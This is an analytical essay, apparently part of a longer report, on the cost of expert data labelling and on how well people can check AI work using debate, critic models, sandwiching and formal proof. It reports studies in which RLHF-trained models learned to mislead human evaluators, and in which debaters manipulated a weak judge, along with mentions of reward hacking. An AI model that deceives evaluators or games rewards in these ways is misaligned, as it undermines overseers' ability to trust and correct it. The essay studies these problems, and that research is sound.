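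Expert data may also be too small a cost for anyone to examine closely. OpenAI's internal forecasts put training data at $500 million, alongside a predicted loss of $14 billion for 2026. Zhu and Kang argue in the title of their article that human data is probably more expensive than the computing used to train leading models, which would give developers a strong reason to check its value. But developers also pay for research experiments, staff and running their models for customers, so whether data counts as a large expense depends on which costs the comparison includes.

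Some of the money buys tests rather than training material. A set of problems that shows where a model fails can be worth buying even if no model ever trains on it. Total spending also doesn't show which fields are worth paying for, since developers could be right to pay tax advisers but wrong to pay poets.

Meta's break with Mercor after the 2026 breach does not show whether expert labels are worth their price. Meta owns nearly half of Scale and could buy similar data there, and outsiders cannot see whether its models got worse. The developers with the best evidence have a commercial reason to keep it private, because publishing it would help competitors decide what to buy.

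### How long a label keeps its value

The speech and language consultant at Mercor said the model learned all it could from her corrections within weeks, which would make those labels worth less. Economists cited by Al Bayan expect the need for human experts to fall as models improve. Recruitment executives disagree and expect reviewing AI work to become a normal part of most office jobs.

A $2,100 problem costs $175 a month if it stays useful for a year, and $1,400 a month if the model masters it in six weeks. The higher monthly cost may still be worthwhile for the developer, which keeps the improved model and can use the same problem to train the next one. The expert bears more of the loss, because her work ends once the model has learned the skill. The developer loses mainly if rivals acquire the same skill just as quickly.

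The consultant's account is also modest evidence that expert corrections improve the model. But she saw only the answers sent to her. Mercor's projects also end when a customer's plans change, so a contractor who stops getting work can't tell whether the model has learned her field or the client has lost interest.

Preference comparisons can also become outdated as models improve. NVIDIA's annotators compared answers from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, and reward models trained on those comparisons may miss the subtler mistakes of later models. Wang and colleagues make a similar complaint about Anthropic's 2022 data, whose answers came from what are now weak models. A tax rubric doesn't become outdated in this way, and a developer can even use it to detect that a later model has lost the skill, at least until the problem leaks into training data.

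### Which tasks justify the price

The evidence on expert labels varies too much between tasks to support a single verdict. Some rows in the table are based only on tests of label accuracy, which don't show whether the trained model would improve.

| Task | Evidence favours | Basis and main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tone and everyday helpfulness | Screened generalists or users | The judgement needs no specialist knowledge, but careless choices need filtering |
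| Sorting text into fixed categories | Automatic labelling by a language model, with human spot checks | The source of the labels barely affected the trained models on the easier task of Donhauser and colleagues |
| Detailed labelling under complicated rules | People trained in the rules | The expert's labels beat crowdworkers' by six points, but there was only one expert |
| Code with good tests, or mathematics with one final answer | Automatic checks | Checks are cheap and ignore style, but experts must write the problems and can get them wrong |
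| Readable, maintainable code | Experienced programmers, tentatively | Wang and colleagues collected such labels, but their coding tests measured only correctness |
| Standard school and college science | Easy questions that generalists can label | Easy data recovered most of the gain for Hase and colleagues, on questions with fixed answers |
| Translation | Professional translators | Crowdworkers shared a preference for literal wording, but the comparison didn't involve training a model |
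| Medical, legal and financial advice | Experts who write reference answers and rubrics | In one health experiment, model-written rubrics did as well as physicians' once the model had reference answers |
| Research-level questions | Several experts per question | Outsiders did little better than guessing, but specialists were also wrong about a third of the time |

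## What the need for experts implies about the limits of human oversight

Human oversight of AI is a person's ability to tell good work from bad in time to act. A developer can buy more oversight by hiring people who know more, but only while such people exist, have the time and charge a price it will pay. Developers now give models problems that no specialist has solved.

A pessimistic argument starts from the fact that training a model and checking its work both require somebody who can recognise a correct result. As tasks get harder, fewer people can do that, and they take longer and cost more. On this argument, some tasks will eventually be too hard for anyone to judge, so hiring experts only delays the point at which people can no longer supervise AI.

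In the market for expert labels, problems that stump a model get more expensive as models improve, mainly because the models already solve more problems. This seems to confirm the argument's claim about cost. But the argument depends on how hard answers are to check, and the price is a poor measure of that.

### Checking is often easier than doing

Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but anyone given the answer, 83 and 97, can confirm it with one multiplication. If most work were like this, far more people could check a task than could do it, and harder tasks would not make checkers scarce.

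Much professional work is only partly easy to check. A tax adviser can quickly confirm that the taxable gain in a client's memo is $100,000. To confirm that the memo leaves nothing out, she has to know everything it should contain, which is most of what she would need to write it. Checking that a program has no security flaws is difficult in the same way, because no single test can show that it has none.

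Training can also make errors harder to find. A model trained on human approval gets the same reward for a wrong answer that its judges accept as for a correct one.

### When training makes mistakes harder to spot

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured this effect. People judged answers from two small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method behind InstructGPT.

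In the reading task, a model received a long passage, a question and two possible answers, then chose one and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators from Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem. They could write their own tests and run the program. Each task used 250 questions, and evaluators did not know which version of the model had produced an answer.

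The researchers trained the reading model in two runs. One used a reward model that imitated people who had judged answers presented with arguments, with no time limit. The other used a reward model that had learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated human evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot.

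| Task and source of the reward | Judgements that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after | Rise in approval, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of argued answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 6.0 |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 9.4 |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 14.3 |

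The models barely improved at the tasks, but evaluators approved their answers more often. In the first row, evaluators did worse than a coin toss between the two answers. If they made mistakes independently, a majority vote among five of them would be right only about 34% of the time.

Evaluators also became more confident in wrong answers. In the reading task, they accepted more wrong answers with 100% confidence, and in the programming task they mostly did so with 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues advise caution about these results because their bonus scheme discouraged evaluators from choosing 50%.

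Evaluators spent 558 seconds on each program from the trained model and 540 on each from the earlier one, and wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain the results. Some of the trained model's wrong programs passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests, while the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to follow, so evaluators relied on tests instead.

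The damage to a developer depends on how often the model is right. If a model is right with probability *q*, and checkers approve a share *t* of right answers and a share *f* of wrong ones, then

$$\text{share of approved work that is wrong} = \frac{(1-q)f}{(1-q)f + qt}$$

If half of a model's programs are right and evaluators approve 80% of those, the acceptance rates in the programming row imply that 27% of approved programs are wrong before training and 37% after. If 90% of the model's programs were right, only 6% of approved programs would be wrong, even at the after-training acceptance rate. Approved work can therefore become more reliable as models improve, even if people get worse at judging it, but the remaining errors are the ones people are least able to catch.

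The evaluators had about three minutes to judge answers about reading passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which take about 15 minutes to read. The people who originally set the correct answers had no time limit. The programming reward was also weak by design. It required the model to pass only two simple tests, so the model could be expected to learn to pass simple tests. Both models were small even for 2024, and Wen and colleagues did not compare more and less capable evaluators.

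In a control experiment, models were rewarded for being correct instead. They improved at the tasks, and their remaining wrong answers misled people far less often, so the fault lay largely in the reward. This supports paying for accurate labels during training, since a more accurate reward should make the finished model easier for people to check. The experiment did not test whether specialists' judgements are accurate enough to have this effect.

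There is little evidence on specialists who judge difficult model output with more time, but mathematics provides a small case. The First Proof challenge consists of ten research-level problems written by leading experts in their fields. OpenAI published an internal model's attempts at all ten in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) and said that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. After experts had commented, OpenAI thought at least five attempts were probably right, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. It also conceded that one proof it had been confident about was wrong. The specialists could still do the checking that OpenAI could not, though those who wrote the problems had the advantage of having already solved them.

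### Splitting the work into parts

Even when nobody can judge a whole piece of work, several people may be able to judge its parts. This is the best reply to the claim that some tasks will have no competent checker. OpenAI's annotators did something similar when they marked mathematical solutions line by line for PRM800K, and a long proof or a company's accounts can be divided in the same way.

However, splitting work into parts lets checkers' small mistakes add up. If a proof has 100 steps and checkers wrongly object to 1% of sound steps, about 63% of sound proofs will attract at least one objection, which somebody more expert has to settle. The parts also have to fit together. A tax adviser and an employment lawyer might each approve their half of a plan to pay staff in shares, and the plan could still fail because the two halves assume different payment dates. Whoever divides the work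 has to understand the whole well enough to see where the parts might conflict, so splitting reduces the need for the scarcest experts but doesn't remove it.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI claimed that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, and the committee wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it. Dividing the proof equally would give each member about 230 pages, but anyone reading the later pages would have to rely on results from the earlier ones. Other specialists can't share the work while the proof is private.

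### Letting a program read the proof

Mathematics is a stronger counterexample to the claim that checking always needs a person who can recognise a correct result, because a program can do much of the checking. In the programming language Lean, someone writes both a mathematical statement and its proof, and the Lean program checks that every step follows from the rules. It rejects the proof if any step doesn't, so nobody has to understand the argument to know that it is valid.

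A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, which can be tricky. Lean's ordinary counting numbers have no negatives, so it evaluates 3 − 5 as 0. A careless statement about differences may be true in Lean but mean something different on paper. Checking the statement takes a specialist, but there is far less to read than in a full proof. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results in a 249-page document, each with a formal proof that a machine can recheck, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). OpenAI took responsibility for the proofs' correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

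Formalising a proof once took people a lot of work, but models can now do much of it. OpenAI announced in September that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

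Human readers were much slower. Almost a month later, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks that the Lean code solves the problem and that the paper contains a different argument, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. The mismatch probably doesn't affect the result, but anyone who wants to learn the method from the paper is reading an argument that Lean has not checked.

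Lean also cannot check whether a result is new. Scientific American reports that the key step in a mathematical result by OpenAI's model Astra combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, and that OpenAI's first announcement did not appear to acknowledge those papers. Mathematicians who knew the literature noticed this. Formal proof helps much less outside mathematics and parts of programming.

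### Checking 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's next release shows how these replies work when there is far more to check. On 6 October 2026, it published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it drew on the advice of an independent group of mathematicians. That group has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

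The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates that this cost $100 to $1,000. At $100 an hour, that would pay for one to ten hours of a mathematician's time, and closely reading an unfamiliar research paper can easily take longer. Some of these results probably cost more to check than to produce.

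About 42% of the results come with a complete Lean proof, which leaves roughly 216 of the 372 families without one. OpenAI warns that unformalised results could contain errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more.

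The error reached the public before anyone caught it, and accounts differ on who found it. OpenAI says an internal audit did, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, credits experts.

Judging OpenAI's published results also requires knowing about the failures it did not publish. Its model attempted about 4,000 problems, and Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants to see those it could not solve. Suppose that the model truly solved 320 problems and produced wrong proofs that nobody noticed on 1.4% of the other 3,680. About 52 of the resulting 372 results, or 14%, would then be wrong. Lean would have rejected the wrong proofs, so they would all be among the 216 families without a formal proof, and nearly one in four of those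 families would be false. The true rate is unknown. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Even the results formalised in Lean still need some human checking. Leech and colleagues wrote that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking this should be much quicker than reading the proofs, but it requires someone who knows each problem well.

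Finding the right reader also takes effort. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an authority on Lean, went through thirty manuscripts connected with his specialty. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the roughly 40-page list of summaries overwhelming.

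Even readers who knew the subject could not understand some papers. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin". The quality varied, though. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, noticed that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

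OpenAI can fix the bad writing, and it has promised clearer papers in future. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, suggests announcing the formally verified manuscripts first, which would have let specialists concentrate on those that Lean had not checked.

The release is good evidence that competent checkers become scarce and slow as the work gets harder. It is weak evidence that they disappear, since there is no sign so far that any of these proofs is beyond a specialist with enough time. No one had to act on the results immediately, so a late correction did little harm. Oversight is harder when an AI agent is moving money or changing a hospital's records, because a correct verdict a month later comes too late to prevent harm.

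### How many hours experts can supply

Mercor pays its contractors roughly $4 million a day, which buys some 38,000 hours of work at about $105 an hour. In September 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were reportedly running at once on Anthropic's main internal platform. If they ran all day, they would work 720,000 hours, or about 19 for every hour that Mercor buys. If all of Mercor's contractors did nothing but check those agents, they could spend about three minutes on each hour of agent work.

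The comparison leaves out a great deal, and the omissions do not all bias it in the same direction. Several make the gap look larger than it is. Mercor is one of several networks, and Anthropic's own staff supervise its agents. An agent may spend much of its hour waiting for a program to finish or repeating a failed attempt. Automatic tests check a lot of code, and a person can often judge the result without following the hours of work that led to it.

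Other omissions make it look smaller. Anthropic is one developer, and the figure covers only one of its platforms. Mercor's contractors spend much of their time writing problems and rubrics instead of checking agents, and the average of $105 includes people hired as generalists. An agent may also produce far more in an hour than a person does, which would leave more to read. The calculation also ignores AI tools that help people check. Because of these omissions, it can't be used to estimate precisely how much of Anthropic's work goes unsupervised.

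People also don't have to check everything. If reviewing an hour of an agent's work took 15 minutes, the 38,000 hours would cover about 21% of the total. Suppose that 1% of agent hours, or 7,200 a day, contained a serious error. A random 21% sample would miss about 5,700 of these, but the 1,500 it included would be more than enough to estimate the error rate and decide whether to stop the agents. Checking the riskiest actions first would catch more errors, if someone can identify those actions.

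Counting hours also treats experts as interchangeable. If a specialist needed 40 hours to check each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, checking them all would take about 29,000 hours, less than Mercor buys in a day. But a tax adviser can't check a proof in number theory, and most mathematicians can't check one outside their own field. At that rate, the thirty manuscripts that Buzzard looked through would take him 1,200 hours, or thirty working weeks. Higher pay might persuade him and his colleagues to drop other work for that long, but training more people in his part of number theory would take years.

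## Whether AI assistance can stand in for expertise

Specialists take years to train, but AI assistants are already available, so an employer of annotators would want to know whether a generalist using one can judge work as well as a specialist. If so, the employer could pay a generalist perhaps $20 an hour instead of paying a tax adviser $100. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight because they are meant to let people supervise AI work that they could not reliably judge unaided.

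The AI assistant is often the same kind of model as the one whose output needs checking. It may give the right answer, but the generalist can't easily tell when it does.

### Sandwiching a model between laypeople and experts

In a 2021 post, Ajeya Cotra, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a way to test such methods. GPT-3 had read far more about illness than most people who answer health questions on Reddit, yet it didn't reliably give good advice. She suggested "sandwiching" a model like this between people who know less about a task and people who know more. An experiment has four steps:

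1. Researchers choose a task on which the model could beat a layperson but not an expert.
2. Laypeople try to get reliable answers out of the model. They may question it, compare its answers or retrain it, but they can't consult experts or read what experts have written.
3. The laypeople stop when they believe that the answers are good.
4. Experts score the result. If it is poor, the researchers change the method and start again.

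The experts must take no part in the experiment until the last step. If a doctor corrected the laypeople halfway through, the doctor's help might be the only reason for a good result. Cotra agreed, in reply to a reader, that the training should use no data from the experts. Another reader doubted that the problem had a neat solution, because businesses have faced it for centuries. A business owner knows what a contract is for and a lawyer knows the law, but an owner who is also a lawyer would usually write a better contract than the two of them together.

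Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version at Anthropic, described in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Surge AI recruited the laypeople, who could chat with an assistant as much as they liked before answering. One task used multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. The other gave people five minutes to answer a question about a story of about 5,000 words.

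| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Layperson alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, with better prompting | 66% | 67% |
| Layperson with model | 75% | 77% |
| Four helped laypeople, voting by confidence | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

Laypeople with AI help closed much of the gap with experts, but not all of it. The researchers also showed them the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which tactics worked. A real overseer would not have that advantage. No experts took part. The researchers scored everyone against existing answer keys, and the 90% expert score on exam questions is a guess at how a committee of specialists would do.

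Bowman and colleagues had five participants for each task, but they left one per task out of their results table for doing so well without AI assistance. On the exam questions, the excluded person scored 84% alone, higher than the combined result of the other four with assistance. On the reading task, the excluded person scored 89%. The researchers couldn't rule out cheating but thought that the two were unusually good at trivia and speed-reading. Two people are too few to settle anything, but this may be the most telling result for an employer, since finding the right generalist may have been worth more than giving an ordinary one AI assistance.

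### When the judge simply agrees

A layperson can beat both a model and their own unaided score without judging the model's work, by answering the questions they know and copying the model on the rest. If somebody knows 30% of the answers for certain and the model is right 57% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer, this tactic scores 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.57, or 70%, 13 points better than the model alone. If the model is right 90% of the time, the same person scores 93%, only three points better. The gain comes from what the person already knew, and it shrinks as models improve.

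Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suspected that this tactic explained some of the earlier success. When they reanalysed the exam questions, they found that people who had exchanged more than one round of messages with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, so this doesn't prove that the questioning did harm.

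They then ran their own experiment, with 192 people from Prolific and questions that few laypeople could answer. The topics were contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four two-option questions, first alone and then after talking to a model they knew was usually but not always right. The researchers picked the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four.

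People scored 55% alone and 71% with the model's help. If they had copied the model's answer every time, they would have scored 75%, so an employer would have got better labels for these questions from the model alone than from generalists using it.

The participants were somewhat discerning, moving about half as far towards the model's answer, in log-odds, when it was wrong as when it was right. The researchers read the 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the participant had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model had given the right answer during the conversation.

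Recchia and colleagues also showed half the participants an argument for each option before the conversation began. This group was more accurate when the model was wrong, but the gain in overall accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. In a second study, people who checked a model's long answers by searching the web became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination usually beat both when the person was better than the AI, but adding a person usually lowered accuracy when the AI was better. By this evidence, an AI assistant is more likely to improve a specialist's work than to bring a generalist's work up to a specialist's level.

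### Models that point out errors

When an assistant answers the question, people are tempted to copy its answer. A critic model instead points out a specific fault, and the person decides whether it is real. This helps because finding an error is often much harder than confirming one.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested AI assistance at OpenAI on summaries of stories, encyclopaedia articles and news. Labellers looked for faults in a summary, either alone or with eight criticisms written by a model. With the criticisms, they found about 50% more faults in about the same time, not counting the time spent writing down the extra ones.

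Finding more faults could just mean that people accepted bad criticisms, so the researchers also had labellers write summaries with a hidden flaw. Labellers with AI help found the flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those without it. The writers of the summaries judged 71% of the criticisms made with help to be valid, compared with 73% of those made without it. The help therefore didn't make labellers noticeably more likely to accept bad criticisms, but even with it they missed more than half of the hidden flaws.

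The task needed no special knowledge, since anyone can compare a summary with its source. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved to programming and trained a critic called CriticGPT. Their contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python. Some inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and then other contractors and the models reviewed it.

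In one example, a program should open files only in a folder called "/safedir". It checks only whether the file's path begins with "/safedir", so files in a folder called "/safedir2" would also pass. A programmer who misses this bug will probably see it at once when CriticGPT points it out, but someone who can't program would have to trust it.

The models caught far more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, although the contractors spent about 50 minutes on each review. On naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones 63% of the time. The researchers thought the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because some, despite their experience with Python, didn't know the particular software libraries.

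CriticGPT also reported many bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with it reported fewer of these than the model did alone and caught about as many real bugs. This is a good reason to keep a person involved, but that person needs to be able to recognise a false alarm. These contractors were domain experts, so the experiment shows that a critic can help experts, not that it can replace them.

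In another test, the critic reviewed ChatGPT training answers, most of them not code, that one contractor had rated flawless. When it flagged a problem, contractors who read the criticism agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. A second contractor without the criticism marked a flawless answer down that far only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic flagged. Even so, they suggest that single human ratings miss many problems, and that a critic can identify which answers are worth paying someone to reread.

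McAleese and colleagues did not train a new model on the improved ratings, which would have been expensive. They note that a critic might remove some human biases but add consistent ones of its own.

### Two models argue and one person decides

A false criticism can fool a generalist, so some researchers let another model answer it. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and a person who knows less than either picks one. Researchers hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They usually compare debate with a single adviser, who is assigned to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

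*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters, mostly members of New York University's debating team. The debaters had read a science-fiction story that the judge had not, and could show the judge short quotations that the software marked as genuine. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar stories with GPT-4 Turbo as the debater. The table shows how often human judges chose the right answer in these two studies and in a newer one, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which used Claude Opus 4.5.

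| Experiment | Judges without help | After one adviser | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Near 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | 41% (debate group), 51% (adviser group) | 49% | 58% |

The result in the second row comes close to what an employer would want. People who had read the stories scored 89% on questions of this kind, although Khan and colleagues expected readers to do better on the clearer questions the study used. But the expertise here consisted of having read a story. Any reader can weigh a genuine quotation from a story, whereas a genuine quotation from the tax code may mislead a layperson who doesn't know that another section overrides it.

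Carro and colleagues wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life, and gave their debaters no hidden text. They arranged for about half of their judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy by 16 points, while a single adviser made no significant difference. But the resulting accuracy was only 58%, which is poor when guessing gives 50%. Part of the rise may also reflect the low starting point, because unsure people who reconsider a two-option question will drift towards 50%.

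When the researchers weighted several people's votes by their confidence after the debate, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. Discussion among the judges did not raise accuracy further. Judgements made with at least 85% confidence were right three-quarters of the time, but they were only 28% of the total. An employer that kept these and sent the rest to experts would still pay for most of the expert labour, and a quarter of the labels it kept would be wrong.

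The 507 participants in these experiments came from Prolific, and the researchers set the correct answers themselves. Like Bowman's and Recchia's experiments, these had no outside specialists to score the results or compete with the laypeople who had help. They are the best recent test of debate with human judges described here, but they don't directly answer the employer's question.

Evidence is mixed on whether the judge needs to be a person. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that models imitating particular kinds of people judged debates on disputed factual claims correctly 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the corresponding human judges. Carro and colleagues found instead that AI judges gained little from debate and sometimes became less accurate. AI feedback is already a cheap source of labels for simple work, but these results don't yet show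 when it is safe to use for harder judgements.

### A persuasive helper that is wrong

Help from a single adviser becomes riskier as the adviser becomes more persuasive. Khan and colleagues had models write up to 16 drafts of each argument and keep the one that another model found most convincing. This made AI judges more accurate when they heard two debaters, because it helped the debater with the right answer more, but less accurate when they heard a single adviser. Michael and colleagues similarly found that debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters were human, but not when they were GPT-4, which was less skilled.

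Whether true claims are more persuasive than false ones seems to depend on what the person judging them already knows. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models argued for true or false claims in conversation. People who were already confident in the truth were harder to persuade otherwise, but true and false claims were equally persuasive to people who started unsure. People gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

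This weakens the case for replacing experts, since employers hire them for the questions on which generalists are unsure. It also suggests that experts contribute knowledge they will hold to even when a model argues better than they do. For example, a tax adviser who knows that the exclusion requires two years in the house will not abandon that rule because a model argues fluently against it.

In a debate, a judge who is unsure of an answer can also see an opponent's reply, but training may teach debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses as well as each other's. In a 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues found that training debaters with a weaker AI judge improved their mathematics but also taught them to manipulate the judge. In another experiment, training through debate led to less reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly, than training with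 ordinary AI feedback. Wen and colleagues had earlier found that even without debate, models trained on approval from weak judges became better at convincing people that wrong answers were right.

### When no expert can score the test

Sandwiching needs experts at its last step to judge whether laypeople succeeded with help, so it can't be used on a research result that no specialist can yet judge. Cotra suggests testing methods where experts do exist, in several fields and with people of different ability. If help lets students match accountants, and lets accountants match specialists in tax disputes, she sees no particular reason why it should stop working just beyond the best specialist.

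Her argument is reasonable for a small step beyond the experts, but weaker for larger ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Engels and colleagues tested oversight methods in four games as the gap in ability between the overseer and the supervised system grew. Debate did best at any given gap, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system got stronger.

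The evidence on critic models is more mixed. Saunders and colleagues found that faults in summaries became harder to point out as the models writing them got larger, but that the models' ability to criticise improved faster, which favours assistance. However, the models could often detect that an answer was poor without being able to explain why, which leaves a generalist with no stated fault to check. The researchers saw no sign that this gap was closing as models got larger.

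These experiments resemble the many-step work of AI agents even less, since most of the evidence comes from questions with two or four options, short programs and summaries. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a 2026 review, concludes that it is too early to rank debate against competing methods for agents in real use.

### What the experts would do instead

Even if AI assistance can't remove the need for experts, it may change how they spend their time. A developer could have specialists write reference judgements to calibrate the helpers, then check a sample of the helpers' work and investigate the most doubtful cases. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) supports the calibration step. A leading model without calibration agreed with the experts' consensus far less often, and rewriting the model's instructions didn't close the gap.

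Suppose a developer needs verdicts on 100,000 answers to tax questions, and that an adviser takes 15 minutes to judge each one. Having advisers judge everything would take 25,000 hours. Instead, three advisers could each judge the same 500 answers to calibrate the helpers, which takes 375 hours. Helped generalists could then judge all 100,000 and the advisers could audit a random sample. To measure an error rate *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, they need to check about

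$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

answers. If the generalists are wrong about 10% of the time and the developer wants to know this to within two percentage points, the advisers must check 864 answers, which takes 216 hours. The experts' total is 591 hours, or 2.4% of the original 25,000. If each generalist took seven minutes per answer, as Recchia's participants did, and earned $20 an hour, the whole project would cost about $292,000 in pay instead of $2.5 million.

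The audit sample stays the same size if the developer orders a million answers, so the saving is largest for big, uniform jobs. Other aims need far more checking:

| What the developer wants to know | Answers to check | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|
| An error rate of about 10%, to within 2 points | 864 | 216 |
| The same for each of 20 areas of tax law | 17,280 | 4,320 |
| That serious errors are rarer than 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000, with none found | 750 |
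| That serious errors are rarer than 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000, with none found | 7,500 |

If each of the 20 areas also needed its own calibration set, the experts would spend 11,820 hours, almost half the time they would need to judge everything themselves. An audit only measures errors, so at an error rate of 10%, about 10,000 wrong verdicts would still go into training.

Experts don't always adapt easily to this new role. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most of the people meant to oversee an AI system that marked students' tests began by marking every test themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They disliked the work and saved no time. Later they decided to check only a subset, such as tests with zero or full marks and tests that the AI had narrowly failed. This subset can't replace the random sample, because the error rate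 among suspicious cases is a poor guide to the error rate among the rest.

Employers also need to know whether experts still notice errors once they have seen the AI's opinion. *EduPanel* (2026) reports a test of this in which twelve experts in Taiwan rated teaching videos without help, then again after seeing an AI's scores, some of which the researchers had changed by at least two points. Employers could run the same check routinely. But the researchers left out planted errors that took outside knowledge to recognise, which are the errors employers pay experts to find.

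The table is also based on the assumption that the advisers are always right. If each adviser were instead wrong on 10% of yes-or-no judgements and the generalists on only 1%, with independent mistakes, the audit would show disagreement on 10.8% of answers, nearly always because the adviser was wrong. A majority vote of three advisers would still be wrong on 2.8%, far too often to confirm an error rate of 1 in 1,000. The advisers would have to review each disputed answer together until they found out who was wrong, which takes much longer than 15 minutes.
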